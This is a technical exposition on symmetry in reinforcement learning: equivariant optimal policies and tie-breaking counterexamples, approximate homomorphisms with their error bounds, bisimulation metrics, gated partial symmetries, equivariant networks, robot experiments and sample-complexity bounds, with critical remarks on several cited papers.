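The T-maze is a counterexample to some common statements of the theorem. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, state that in a group-invariant MDP the optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(gs) = g\,\pi^*(s).$$

Their application is a robot arm that receives an image centred on its gripper, with rotations as the symmetries. Suppose the task is to pick up a block, and two identical blocks lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the gripper. A half-turn leaves the image unchanged but reverses every sideways movement. Only a movement equal to its own reverse satisfies the equation, so the gripper would have to stay where it is, although moving to either block would be optimal.

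The proof in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* defines $\pi^*(s)$ as the action that maximises $Q^*(s,a)$ and then carries the maximisation through the symmetry. Each step is valid for the set of maximising actions, but when several actions tie, the conclusion doesn't follow for a policy that picks one of them.

*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) makes a weaker claim, that at least one deterministic optimal policy is equivariant. This is also false in the T-maze. Zhen and colleagues try to prove it by fixing an order on the actions and always taking the first optimal one. The proof assumes that the symmetry preserves this order, which is impossible when the symmetry swaps two actions, as mirroring swaps left and right. Their proof for random policies doesn't need this assumption and is sound.

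The equation for a deterministic policy holds if every state has only one optimal action, because a symmetry that maps one state to another must then map the first state's optimal action to the second's. If there are ties, an equivariant deterministic optimal policy exists exactly when every state has an optimal action that is left unchanged by all the symmetries that leave the state unchanged. We can then construct the policy by choosing such an action for one state in each orbit and applying the symmetries to get the actions for the other states.

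The robot's room passes this test. The mirror leaves only B and E in place, and in both cells going up is optimal and unchanged by the mirror. The robot can also go up from D and F, right from A and left from C. If the charger were in corner A, the robot could stay there by pushing against either of two walls. The relabelling that swaps those two moves and changes nothing else is an automorphism, so no deterministic optimal policy would be equivariant under all the automorphisms. The tie has no visible effect here, since the robot stays in the corner either way.

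### Averaging a policy over the group

Another way to get an equivariant policy is to take any policy and average it with its transformed versions:

$$\pi_G(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \pi(ga \mid gs).$$

If the original policy is optimal, the average is too, because every transformed version takes only optimal actions. In the T-maze, averaging a policy that always turns left gives one that turns left or right with equal probability at the junction.

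*Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2024) goes further and argues that, under an assumption of unbiasedness, averaging always improves a policy because the average lies closer to the optimal policy, which the paper takes to be equivariant. But being closer to an optimal policy doesn't guarantee more reward. Suppose a robot goes left in every cell of the T-maze, even in the right arm. Starting from the junction, it reaches the left end in two steps and gets the optimal value of 0.81. Averaging mixes this plan with its mirror image, which always goes right. The robot then flips a coin in every cell and wanders back and forth, so its value from the junction falls to about 0.68. Averaging does help a robot that starts in the right arm, but only raises its value from 0.73 to 0.76.

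The robot's indifference between left and right also depends on its goal being a sum of rewards. De Santi and colleagues study agents that explore to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the concentration of a pollutant around its source. Suppose a robot runs through the T-maze many times to measure the pollution at both ends. If it always turns left, it never measures the right end, so it does worse than a robot that flips a coin. If it knows that the pollution is the same at both ends, it can pool its measurements, and it no longer matters which way it turns. De Santi and colleagues build this pooling into their measure of error. They then break the exploration problem into a series of ordinary MDPs and prove that the reward in each one has the required symmetry, so they can solve each one in the quotient and lift the result.

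### When the goal moves too

So far, the symmetries have preserved the reward. A dynamics-preserving permutation may instead move the reward to other states, and there is still an exact relation between the two problems. Let $R^{\phi}$ be the reward function that results from moving $R$ along with the states and actions:

$$R^{\phi}(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) = R(s,a).$$

If $\phi$ and the matchings $\alpha_s$ preserve the transitions, then for every state $s$,

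$$V^*_{R^{\phi}}(\phi(s)) = V^*_R(s).$$

To prove this, define a function $W$ by $W(\phi(s)) = V^*_R(s)$. This gives $W$ a value in every state, because $\phi$ is a permutation. The Bellman equation for $R$ gives

$$W(\phi(s)) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_R(s') \Big]$$

$$= \max_a \Big[ R^{\phi}(\phi(s), \alpha_s(a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a))\, W(\phi(s')) \Big].$$

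As $a$ runs through the actions in $s$, $\alpha_s(a)$ runs through the actions in $\phi(s)$, and as $s'$ runs through all states, so does $\phi(s')$. The second line is therefore the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for $R^{\phi}$ in state $\phi(s)$, so $W$ solves that equation. Since the solution is unique, $W = V^*_{R^{\phi}}$. The Q-values match in the same way, so $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $R$ exactly when $\alpha_s(a)$ is optimal in $\phi(s)$ under $R^{\phi}$. If $\phi$ preserves the reward, the lemma reduces to the earlier result.

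Mirroring the robot's room top to bottom moves the charger from B to E and swaps A with D. With the charger in B, the value of A is 9 and the best move from A is right. The lemma implies that with the charger in E, the value of D is also 9 and the best move from D is also right, since this mirror doesn't affect left and right.

The condition on the transitions is necessary. Swapping only A and B also moves the charger from B to A but leaves F in place. F is two steps from B and three from A, so F's value drops from 8.1 to 7.29.

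### Forecasts without knowing the goal

The lemma is useful to an observer who knows the environment's layout but not the agent's goal, such as someone who has a plan of the room but doesn't know where the charger is. This observer can't tell which way the robot will go from A, but does know that for every charger position that makes right optimal in A, the mirrored position makes left optimal in C. The same correspondence lets the observer reason from behaviour to goals. If a route from A is evidence for some charger positions, the mirrored route from C is equally good evidence for the mirrored positions.

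To turn this into probabilities, the observer needs beliefs about the goal. If those beliefs give $R$ and $R^{\phi}$ the same probability for every reward function $R$, then

$$\Pr(a \text{ is optimal in } s) = \Pr(\alpha_s(a) \text{ is optimal in } \phi(s)).$$

Suppose only one end of the T-maze has a reward, and the observer thinks each end is equally likely to have it. To the observer, left and right are then equally likely to be optimal at the junction. The observer would make the same forecast for a robot that flips a coin between two equal rewards, but here the reward's location determines the optimal turn, and the observer is uncertain only because they do not know where the reward is.

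The lemma doesn't supply the symmetric beliefs. If whoever sets up the maze usually puts the reward on the left, the observer should expect the robot to turn left, even though the maze is symmetric.

### Ties and inequivalent actions

Exact symmetry doesn't determine how an agent breaks ties. In the T-maze with equal rewards, a program that takes the first optimal action it lists will turn left every time if "left" is listed first. A program that samples uniformly among the optimal actions will turn left half the time. Nothing in the MDP favours either program. Even an equivariant policy may need a tie-breaker when it is run. Yeung and colleagues sometimes run their trained agent by taking its most probable gate at each step, and if two gates are exactly tied, the choice between them has to come from outside the policy. For a trained policy, the training process itself may break the tie,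 so predicting the result requires evidence about training.

We also can't use symmetry to rank actions that no symmetry swaps. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in any of the room's six cells. Right is then optimal from A for four charger positions (B, C, E and F), and down is optimal for three (D, E and F), with ties for E and F. The lemma implies that the other three corners have the same pair of numbers, but we have to work out the numbers themselves from the layout. In a square room, a reflection about the diagonal through A would swap right and down, so the two numbers would have to be equal.

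Knowing that the rewards are symmetric doesn't help much with this either. For a robot in E, mirror-symmetric rewards can make any of the four moves optimal. If the charger is in B, the best move is up. If it is in E, the best move is down, because pushing against the wall keeps the robot in place. With chargers in both D and F, left and right are equally good. The mirror symmetry excludes only the cases in which exactly one of left and right is optimal.

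## What remains when a symmetry is only approximate or partial?

A homomorphism requires merged states to match exactly. If a charger on the left of a room gives a reward of 1 per step and its mirror image on the right gives 0.99, no homomorphism merges them, even if they are alike in every other way. In 2004, Ravindran and Barto extended their theory to approximate homomorphisms, which allow small mismatches.

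An approximate homomorphism uses the same maps $f$ and $g_s$ as an exact one, but allows a reward error $\varepsilon_R$ and a transition error $\varepsilon_P$. For every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$|R(s,a) - \bar R(f(s), g_s(a))| \le \varepsilon_R,$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\bar s'} \Big| \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = \bar s'} P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(\bar s' \mid f(s), g_s(a)) \Big| \le \varepsilon_P.$$

The left side of the second line is the total variation distance between two distributions over blocks, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of blocks. If both errors are zero, the homomorphism is exact.

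### How small errors add up

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that all values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between an optimal Q-value in the original MDP and the matching Q-value in the smaller one. Three things contribute to it. The immediate reward can be off by $\varepsilon_R$. The agent can land in the wrong block with probability $\varepsilon_P$, which costs at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Finally, the values of the next states can themselves be off by $\Delta$. The last two lie one step ahead, so we multiply them by $\gamma$:

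$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \gamma\,\frac{\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma\, \varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Chang and colleagues derive a bound of this form for the difference between an environment and a symmetrised version of it. Their bound has an extra factor of 2 in the transition term because they also allow negative rewards.

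When both errors equal $\varepsilon$, the bound simplifies to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so making the agent's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, ten times as long makes the bound a hundred times as large. With both errors at 0.01 and a discount rate of 0.9, the bound is 1 and the largest possible value is 10. At a discount rate of 0.99, both are 100, and the bound is uninformative because any two values between 0 and 100 differ by at most 100.

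Part of this growth comes from counting some errors twice. When the agent lands in the wrong block, its value can't be off by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the derivation adds $\gamma\Delta$ in that case too. If we add $\gamma\Delta$ only when the agent lands in the right block, the denominator becomes $1 - \gamma(1-\varepsilon_P)$. The bound drops to about 0.92 at a discount rate of 0.9 and to about 50 at 0.99.

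The bound cannot be tightened without more information. Suppose the charger on the right gives a reward of 0.99 per step and has a 1% chance at every step of breaking the robot, which then earns nothing. A model that merges it with the perfect charger on the left, which gives 1 per step, has an error of 0.01 in both reward and transition probability. At a discount rate of 0.99, staying at the left charger is worth 100 and staying at the right one is worth 49.75. A far-sighted agent can lose about half its value to a 1% mismatch because it relies on the charger for so many steps.

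### Predicting values and predicting actions

An observer may care only about which action the agent takes. The best action in the smaller MDP must also be best in the original if its lead over the other actions is more than twice the error in the Q-values. In the six-cell room with the charger in B, moving right from A beats the next-best move by 0.9 at a discount rate of 0.9, and by 0.99 at a discount rate of 0.99. The lead hardly grows because a wasted step loses about one step's reward at either rate. The simple bound therefore guarantees the move only if both errors are below about 0.0045 at a discount rate of 0.9, and 0.00005 at 0.99.

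A model that gets values wrong can often still predict the optimal actions, because its errors matter for actions only if they favour one action over another. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at every step, whatever it does, and our model ignores this. At a discount rate of 0.99, the charger's cell is worth about 50, but the model predicts 100. The optimal moves are still the same, because a constant risk of breakdown has the same effect as a lower discount rate, here 0.9801, and moving closer to the charger is optimal at any discount rate.

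When actions are tied, however, even a tiny error can overturn a prediction about behaviour. If the left end of the T-maze gives a reward of 1 and the right end gives 0.999, every optimal policy turns left at the junction. The equivariant policy, which flips a coin, is no longer optimal, but it loses only about 0.0004 of the optimal return of 0.81. In general, a policy that is optimal in the smaller MDP loses at most twice the bound when we lift it to the original. We can therefore use an approximate symmetry to show that behaving symmetrically loses little return, but not that an optimal agent behaves symmetrically.

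### Bisimulation metrics

Total variation ignores how bad the wrong destination is. A 1% chance of a breakdown and a 1% chance of a slightly weaker charger count the same. Bisimulation metrics, which Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced in 2004, fix this by measuring how different two states are for an agent's purposes:

$$d(s,u) = \max_a \Big[ |R(s,a) - R(u,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a), P(\cdot \mid u,a)\big) \Big].$$

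$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance. To turn one distribution into another, we move probability between states, and $W_d$ is the smallest possible sum of $p \cdot d(x,y)$ over all the moves, where each move takes probability $p$ from state $x$ to state $y$. The definition of $d$ uses $d$ itself, so we compute it as in value iteration, starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula until they converge. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

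For the two chargers at a discount rate of 0.99, the bisimulation distance equals the difference between their values, about 50.25. Suppose that the fault, instead of breaking the robot, permanently moves it to a weaker charger that gives 0.98 per step. The total variation distance is still 0.01, so the simple bound is still 100. But the bisimulation distance falls to about 1.5, and the values are 100 and 98.5. A far-sighted agent's value may therefore be quite predictable despite errors in the transitions, as long as those errors lead to states of similar value.

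Like bisimulation, this metric matches actions by name, so it separates the mirror images A and C. Rosas describes an alternative that compares each action with its closest counterpart in the other state, which puts A and C at distance zero. This alternative often takes a great deal of computation.

A distance between states also doesn't divide them into blocks by itself, because $s$ and $t$ can be 0.2 apart even if both are within 0.1 of $u$. Similarly, a permutation that is only approximately a symmetry may change every transition probability slightly when we apply it once but a lot when we apply it ten times, so its orbits can contain states that are not at all alike.

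### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

A learning agent often gets its information from images, and then a transformation can also produce images that never occur. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguish three ways in which a symmetry imposed on a model can relate to the task:

- It is correct if every transformed input can occur and the right output transforms along with it.
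- It is incorrect if some transformed input can occur and has a different right output.
- It is extrinsic if the transformed inputs never occur.

For a robot in the six-cell room with the charger in B, the left-right mirror is correct. The top-bottom mirror is incorrect, because it turns going up from B into going down from E, where the robot should go up. A symmetry can also be extrinsic. For example, if a camera views a table from an angle, rotating its picture gives a picture the camera never takes, although rotating the objects on the table gives one it could take.

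An incorrect symmetry limits how well a model can do, however much data it has. In one experiment, a network saw two pictures of three toy ducks and had to identify by which multiple of 45 degrees the ducks had turned. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the right answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. A network that ignores rotations of the scene has to give the same answer in both cases. It can still be right about turns of 0 and 180 degrees, which are their own opposites. For the other six turns, it can be right at most half of the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most

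$$\tfrac{2}{8} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{6}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 62.5\%.$$

The trained network's accuracy matched this ceiling, and an ordinary network did better.

Wang and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms that learn by trial and error from camera images. In the random-reflection experiment, the environment flipped the image left to right with probability 1/2 at every step, and then top to bottom with probability 1/2. Only the image changed, so the correct arm movement stayed the same. The equivariant learner had to flip its movement along with the image and barely learned anything, but an ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

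Without the random flips, the same kind of equivariant learner beat every alternative tested on five tasks, including picking up blocks and opening a drawer. The camera was again at an angle, so the symmetry was extrinsic. The network had the same constraint in both experiments, but the constraint became harmful when flipped pictures occurred and required different movements from the ones it imposed. An extrinsic symmetry is likewise harmless for an observer, because it relates situations that occur to situations that don't, and so yields no prediction that the agent's behaviour could contradict.

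### Symmetries that fail in a few places

Under these definitions, a symmetry fails if it has even one exception. Suppose a partition separates B from C in the robot's room. The robot can still go right from A to the charger, but from C it has to go around through F and E. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 9 and C is worth 7.29. The mirror symmetry fails for four of the 24 cell-action pairs: moving right from A, moving left from C, and moving left or right from B.

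To see what happens to an agent that assumes the mirror anyway, we can average the room with its mirror image, as Chang and colleagues do for any finite group:

$$R_E(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} R(gs, ga), \qquad P_E(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} P(gs' \mid gs, ga).$$

In the averaged room, moving right from A and moving left from C each succeed half the time. Both cells are worth about 8.18, and the best move from C is left. In the real room, a robot that follows this policy from C pushes against the partition forever and earns no reward.

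The errors also reach moves for which the mirror holds exactly. Going up from D leads to A, and going up from F leads to C, as the mirror requires. These moves are worth 8.1 and about 6.56 in the real room, but both are worth about 7.36 in the averaged one, because their values are computed from the wrong values of A and C. Each round of value iteration carries the errors one step further. Chang and colleagues show this spread in a grid with obstacles by rotating the goal by 90 degrees while leaving the obstacles in place. The relative error in the values was large where the original obstacles overlapped with their rotated images and faded gradually with distance. A learner with the rotation built in chose suboptimal moves in the affected area.

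Their remedy is the partially group-invariant MDP. It has a gate $\lambda(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the averaged environment with the real one, whose rewards and transitions are $R$ and $P$:

$$R_H = (1-\lambda) R_E + \lambda R, \qquad P_H = (1-\lambda) P_E + \lambda P.$$

If $\delta(s,a)$ bounds the error that averaging causes in one step of value iteration, the final Q-values are off by at most

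$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{s,a}\, (1-\lambda(s,a))\, \delta(s,a).$$

The error is zero if the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails. In the robot's room, this means setting the gate to 1 for four pairs and using the mirror symmetry for the other 20.

An agent that learns from experience doesn't know in advance where the symmetry fails, so it has to detect the failures:

1. Two neural networks learn to predict the next state. One has the symmetry built in and the other doesn't.
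2. The agent measures how much their predictions differ, using total variation distance if the states are discrete.
3. It labels a state-action pair as broken if the disagreement is unusually large, for example more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.
4. A third network learns the gate from these labels. The gate then decides whether the agent uses Q-values that respect the symmetry or unconstrained ones.

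For moving right from A, the symmetric predictor can at best assign probability 1/2 each to the charger's cell and A. The unconstrained one can learn that the move always reaches the charger, so their predictions then differ by 0.5. The threshold in the third step is relative, so setting it requires a rough idea of how common the failures are. Chang and colleagues tested this in two robot simulations. One worked best with a high threshold and the other with a low one.

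The researchers tested the method on a 15 × 15 grid with 0 to 40 obstacles, using 90-degree rotations as the symmetries. They trained each learner for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. Without obstacles, the gated learner did as well as a strictly equivariant one. As the number of obstacles rose, the strictly equivariant learner's returns fell fastest, and the gated learner's lead over the alternatives widened. The gated learner also did best in layouts with 10 and 30 obstacles when half of the obstacles could be crossed at a penalty of 0.5, which breaks the symmetry through the rewards. In a layout with 40 obstacles, the researchers made moves go in the intended direction only 65% of the time. The gated learner again did best, but the strictly equivariant one recovered somewhat, because a random slip can carry it past an obstacle.

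The results for simulated robots were more mixed. The gated learner was clearly best at making a four-legged robot walk. A strictly equivariant learner achieved higher final returns with a swimming robot, whose left-right symmetry is nearly exact. When a robot arm had to reach a given position and orientation, strict equivariance made learning unstable or caused it to collapse, and the gated learner did best by relying more on its unconstrained part.

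These experiments support the gate better than they support the error bound. If an obstacle in the grid blocks a move but not its three rotated versions, the averaged environment lets the move succeed with probability 3/4, so the transition error is 0.75. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, this makes the bound far larger than any possible value. The bound explains why opening the gate at the broken pairs helps, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

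The gate is of little use if a symmetry fails almost everywhere, as when gravity breaks the symmetry between up and down, because the agent then learns mostly without the symmetry. Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding imaginary controls until the dynamics become symmetric. An equivariant policy chooses among the enlarged set of controls, and another function converts its choice into a control that the machine really has. Bousias and colleagues call the added symmetries "extrinsic", but Wang and colleagues use that word differently. The method reduced collisions in tests with swarms of simulated quadrotors. However, the conversion doesn't have to preserve the symmetry, so the real machine's behaviour may not show that symmetry at all.

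### Merging states without a homomorphism

Some useful simplifications aren't close to being homomorphisms. For example, we might want to treat each room of a building as a single state. A homomorphism can't do this, because a robot next to a door can leave the room in one step and a robot in the far corner can't.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, solve this by matching each action of the smaller model with a whole route. The action "go to the next room" is realizable if, from every cell where the robot can enter the present room, some policy takes it to the next room about as quickly and reliably, and with about as much reward on the way, as the smaller model predicts. They prove that every homomorphism gives a perfectly realizable abstraction, but not the other way round.

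The entrances matter because the robot's distance from the exit depends on where it came in. In one of their examples, reaching the exit takes 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. At a discount rate of 0.95, a reward at the exit is worth 57% of its full amount from the first entrance and 34% from the second, so no single value is right for both. The model can record which room the robot was in before, which distinguishes the two entrances if they lead from different rooms. In this example they lead from the same room, so the space would have to be divided into rooms differently.

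The guarantee again weakens with foresight. Let $\alpha$ be the largest shortfall in reward within a room, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\beta$ be the largest shortfall in the discounted probability of reaching the intended room. With $n$ rooms and a discount rate of $\bar\gamma$ in the smaller model, the real policy falls short of the model's promise by at most

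$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta n}{(1-\gamma)^2 (1-\bar\gamma)}.$$

At a discount rate of 0.99, $\alpha = 0.01$ is enough to make this 100 out of 100. Even a perfect realizable abstraction supports weaker predictions than a homomorphism does. It guarantees that a route with the specified result exists, so it can support a forecast of which rooms a good agent will visit, but not of its individual moves.

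In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) let each abstract state stand for a probability distribution over the original states, and its value is the average of their values under that distribution. They prove that this works for every policy if every action's next-state distribution is a weighted sum of the chosen distributions, where the weights may be negative. For example, two abstract states are enough if every action moves the agent according to one of two distributions or a mixture of them. They argue that a homomorphism would need at least three if an equal mixture occurs, because it would have to keep the two distributions and the mixture separate.

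Zhao and colleagues conclude that their condition is strictly weaker than a homomorphism's, but the robot's room is a counterexample. Every cell there is the certain result of some move, so their condition requires six abstract states, whereas the coarsest homomorphism has three. Their condition requires the averages to be right for every policy, including those that treat mirror images differently, while a homomorphism preserves values only for policies that come from the quotient. In their own experiments, the exact condition also allowed no reduction in Four Rooms, a standard grid of four connected rooms.

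When a symmetry is only approximate or partial, an approximate method can still merge states, with a lower bound on performance. Using half as many abstract states as the exact condition requires, it learned faster than seven other methods on most problems with 3,600 to 6,400 states. In Four Rooms it was no better than the others, and almost none of the methods beat ordinary planning without merging.

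For Rosas's probabilistic mergers, the error in the optimal values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error is how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error is measured by a bisimulation metric. More practice reduces only the learning error, which is why Rosas gives a rule for when to switch to a finer merging.

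Rosas tested this on Four Rooms, on a taxi task where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, and on DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door. The table shows how much of the original state-action pairs each method keeps. For the probabilistic mergers, the figure is an effective number calculated from the information they retain at the first stage where the resulting policy was optimal.

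| Task | Bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Rosas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact homomorphisms hardly simplify Four Rooms, yet an agent can act optimally there with about a third of the detail. This is possible because Rosas's method allows errors in the values as long as the best action still ranks highest. An observer who used the same merged states could therefore predict the agent's actions in these tasks, but would estimate its reward less reliably.

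## What happens when symmetry is built into a learning agent?

An agent's designer can force it to behave symmetrically, which a symmetric environment alone doesn't do. Many learning agents choose actions with a neural network, which takes a description of the state and gives a probability for each action. These probabilities depend on numbers called weights, which training adjusts to increase the reward. If the designer permits only weights that respect a symmetry, every policy the network can represent is equivariant, whether the policy is good or bad. In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues published a general method for building such networks, which they call MDP homomorphic networks.

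### The permitted weights

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights $W$. Most layers then apply a simple function to each result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a symmetry $g$ transforms a layer's input by the matrix $L_g$ and should transform its output by the matrix $K_g$. Transforming before the layer and transforming after it must then give the same result:

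$$K_g W = W L_g \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

To find weights that satisfy this condition, we can average any matrix over the group:

$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, W L_g.$$

The average $S(W)$ satisfies the condition because, for any member $h$ of the group, $K_h^{-1} S(W) L_h$ is an average of the same terms in a different order. $S$ also leaves unchanged any matrix that already satisfies the condition, so it is a projection onto the permitted weights.

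In the cart-pole problem, four numbers describe the state: the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the velocities of both. The two actions push the cart left or right. The mirror changes the sign of all four numbers and swaps the actions. If the network has a single layer, its matrix has one row of weights for each action, and the projection replaces the top row with half the difference between the rows and the bottom row with the negative of that. For example,

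$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 3 & -2 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad S(W) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only four of the eight weights are now free. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and everything else is zero, the projected matrix gives "left" a score of 0.3 and "right" a score of −0.3. Each action's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so the agent pushes left with probability 0.65. This is wrong because the cart should move under the falling pole. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the left, the agent pushes right with probability 0.65, which is equally wrong.

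Deeper networks need one more step, because ReLU doesn't respect changes of sign: it turns −2 into 0 and 2 into 2. Van der Pol and colleagues therefore arrange the intermediate numbers so that symmetries only permute them. For the cart-pole, they come in pairs that the mirror swaps, and applying ReLU before or after a swap gives the same result. A layer that connects one pair to another must have the form

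$$\begin{pmatrix} a & c \\ c & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

If every layer is equivariant, so is the whole network. The same method yields value networks, whose output should stay the same when the state is mirrored. In these networks, the last layer gives both members of each pair the same weight.

To train the network, van der Pol and colleagues project many random matrices and extract a set of basis matrices $V_1, \dots, V_r$ from the results. They write each layer's weights as $W = c_1 V_1 + \dots + c_r V_r$. Training adjusts only the coefficients, and any choice of coefficients gives permitted weights.

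### Mirrored behaviour at every stage of training

It follows that

$$\pi(ga \mid gs) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

holds for every state, action and member of the group, from the random initial weights to the final ones. The theorems about optimal policies guarantee only that some optimal policy is equivariant, and an agent may find a different one or never reach an optimum. Here, an observer who knows the architecture can transfer a prediction from one state to its mirror image without knowing the reward or how far training has progressed. If the environment's transitions are symmetric too, whole runs transfer, because a run from $s$ has the same probability as the mirrored run from $gs$. The architecture alone doesn't tell the observer which way the agent will push.

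A symmetric MDP has an optimal policy that is equivariant, so restricting an agent to equivariant policies doesn't lower the best return it can achieve. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* for agents that practise a range of distinct behaviours without reward. The paper's measure of how distinct the behaviours are also has an equivariant optimum.

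In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues tested their networks on the cart-pole (25 random seeds), a grid world where a predator chases its prey (20 seeds), and the video game Pong (15 seeds). The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones with about as many weights. They also beat networks built in the same way from random or asymmetric basis matrices, so the advantage came from the symmetry. The Pong runs covered only the first 15 million frames, whereas training usually takes 50 to 200 million, so they are evidence of faster early learning but not of better final play. The advantage was much smaller in Breakout, another video game.

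### Robots

Later work applied the idea to robot arms, where rotating the objects on a table should rotate the arm's movements. In experiments with simulated arms, Wang and colleagues found that the equivariant learner's advantage shrank as they lowered the camera from directly overhead. The equivariant learner performed worse, especially between 30 and 15 degrees, while an ordinary network mostly did as well as before.

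More recent systems often learn by imitation. *EfficientFlow* (2025) builds rotations in the plane into a policy for a robot arm, and *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) extends the approach to three dimensions, aiming to learn from few demonstrations. *SymVD* (2026) trains an equivariant policy to copy a large general-purpose robot model. One reason to use imitation is that an equivariant policy has fewer behaviours to explore and may not learn well without an expert to guide it.

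A test with doors shows the transfer of behaviour most directly. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and push doors open. Some learners practised on both right- and left-handed doors, and others only on right-handed ones. One group of learners used data augmentation, which adds a mirrored copy of each experience to the training data. The imbalance in the table is the difference between the success rates on the two kinds of door, as a percentage of their average. It is 200 if the robot opens only one kind.

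| Learner | Doors in training | Mean success | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right-handed | 43% | 200 |
| Ordinary | Both | 61% | 12 |
| Augmented | Right-handed | 54% | 3.0 |
| Augmented | Both | 50% | 3.8 |
| Equivariant | Right-handed | 66% | 1.0 |
| Equivariant | Both | 60% | 1.7 |

The equivariant learner opened left-handed doors about as often as right-handed ones, although it had never practised on left-handed doors. It also opened both kinds on a real robot. The evidence that it opens more doors overall than the ordinary learner is weak, because each learner was run with only three seeds and the equivariant learners' success rates had standard deviations of 17 and 23 percentage points. Su and colleagues conclude that the equivariant learner outperforms the ordinary one, but they compare the best version of each, and those two versions practised on different doors. Among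 learners that practised on both kinds, the ordinary one had a slightly higher mean success rate.

### How much experience symmetry saves

*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, bounds how much experience a learner needs. The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and a finite group preserves both. An episode counts as a mistake if the expected return of the learner's policy is more than $\epsilon$ below the optimum.

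Without symmetry, Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill proved in 2015 that a suitable learner makes at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^2\, C\, |S|\,|A|}{\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

mistakes with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here, $C$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair, and $\tilde{O}$ hides logarithmic factors. The 2026 theorem applies this result to the quotient MDP, whose optimal policies lift to optimal policies of the original. If $|G_S|$, $|G_A|$ and $|G_C|$ are the sizes of the orbits of states, actions and successor states, the bound becomes

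$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^2\, C\, |S|\,|A|}{|G_S|\,|G_A|\,|G_C|\;\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The paper also states a lower bound on the number of mistakes, which shrinks by the factor $|G_S|\,|G_A|$:

$$\tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{H^2\, |S|\,|A|}{|G_S|\,|G_A|\;\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta + c}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant.

Dividing by the sizes of the state and action orbits separately can overstate the saving. A mirror symmetry like the cart-pole's swaps states in pairs and also swaps the two actions, so the formula divides the number of state-action pairs by four. But the number only halves, because mirroring $(s, \text{left})$ gives $(gs, \text{right})$ and mirroring again gives back $(s, \text{left})$, so each orbit has two members. In general, a symmetry group can reduce the number of pairs by at most a factor of the group's size. The argument works if we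 replace $|S|\,|A|$ with the number of state-action pairs in the quotient and $C$ with the quotient's successor count.

The paper's main example avoids this problem. An agent on a ring of $N$ cells moves one or two cells in either direction, looking for a goal and avoiding mines. The state includes the positions of the goal and the mines. Rotating everything preserves the game and leaves the actions unchanged, so the bound shrinks by a factor of exactly $N$. The paper also plots a reduction of five orders of magnitude for a ring with 100,000 states and 100,000 rotations. But all states would then be equivalent, so the agent would have nothing to learn about where to go.

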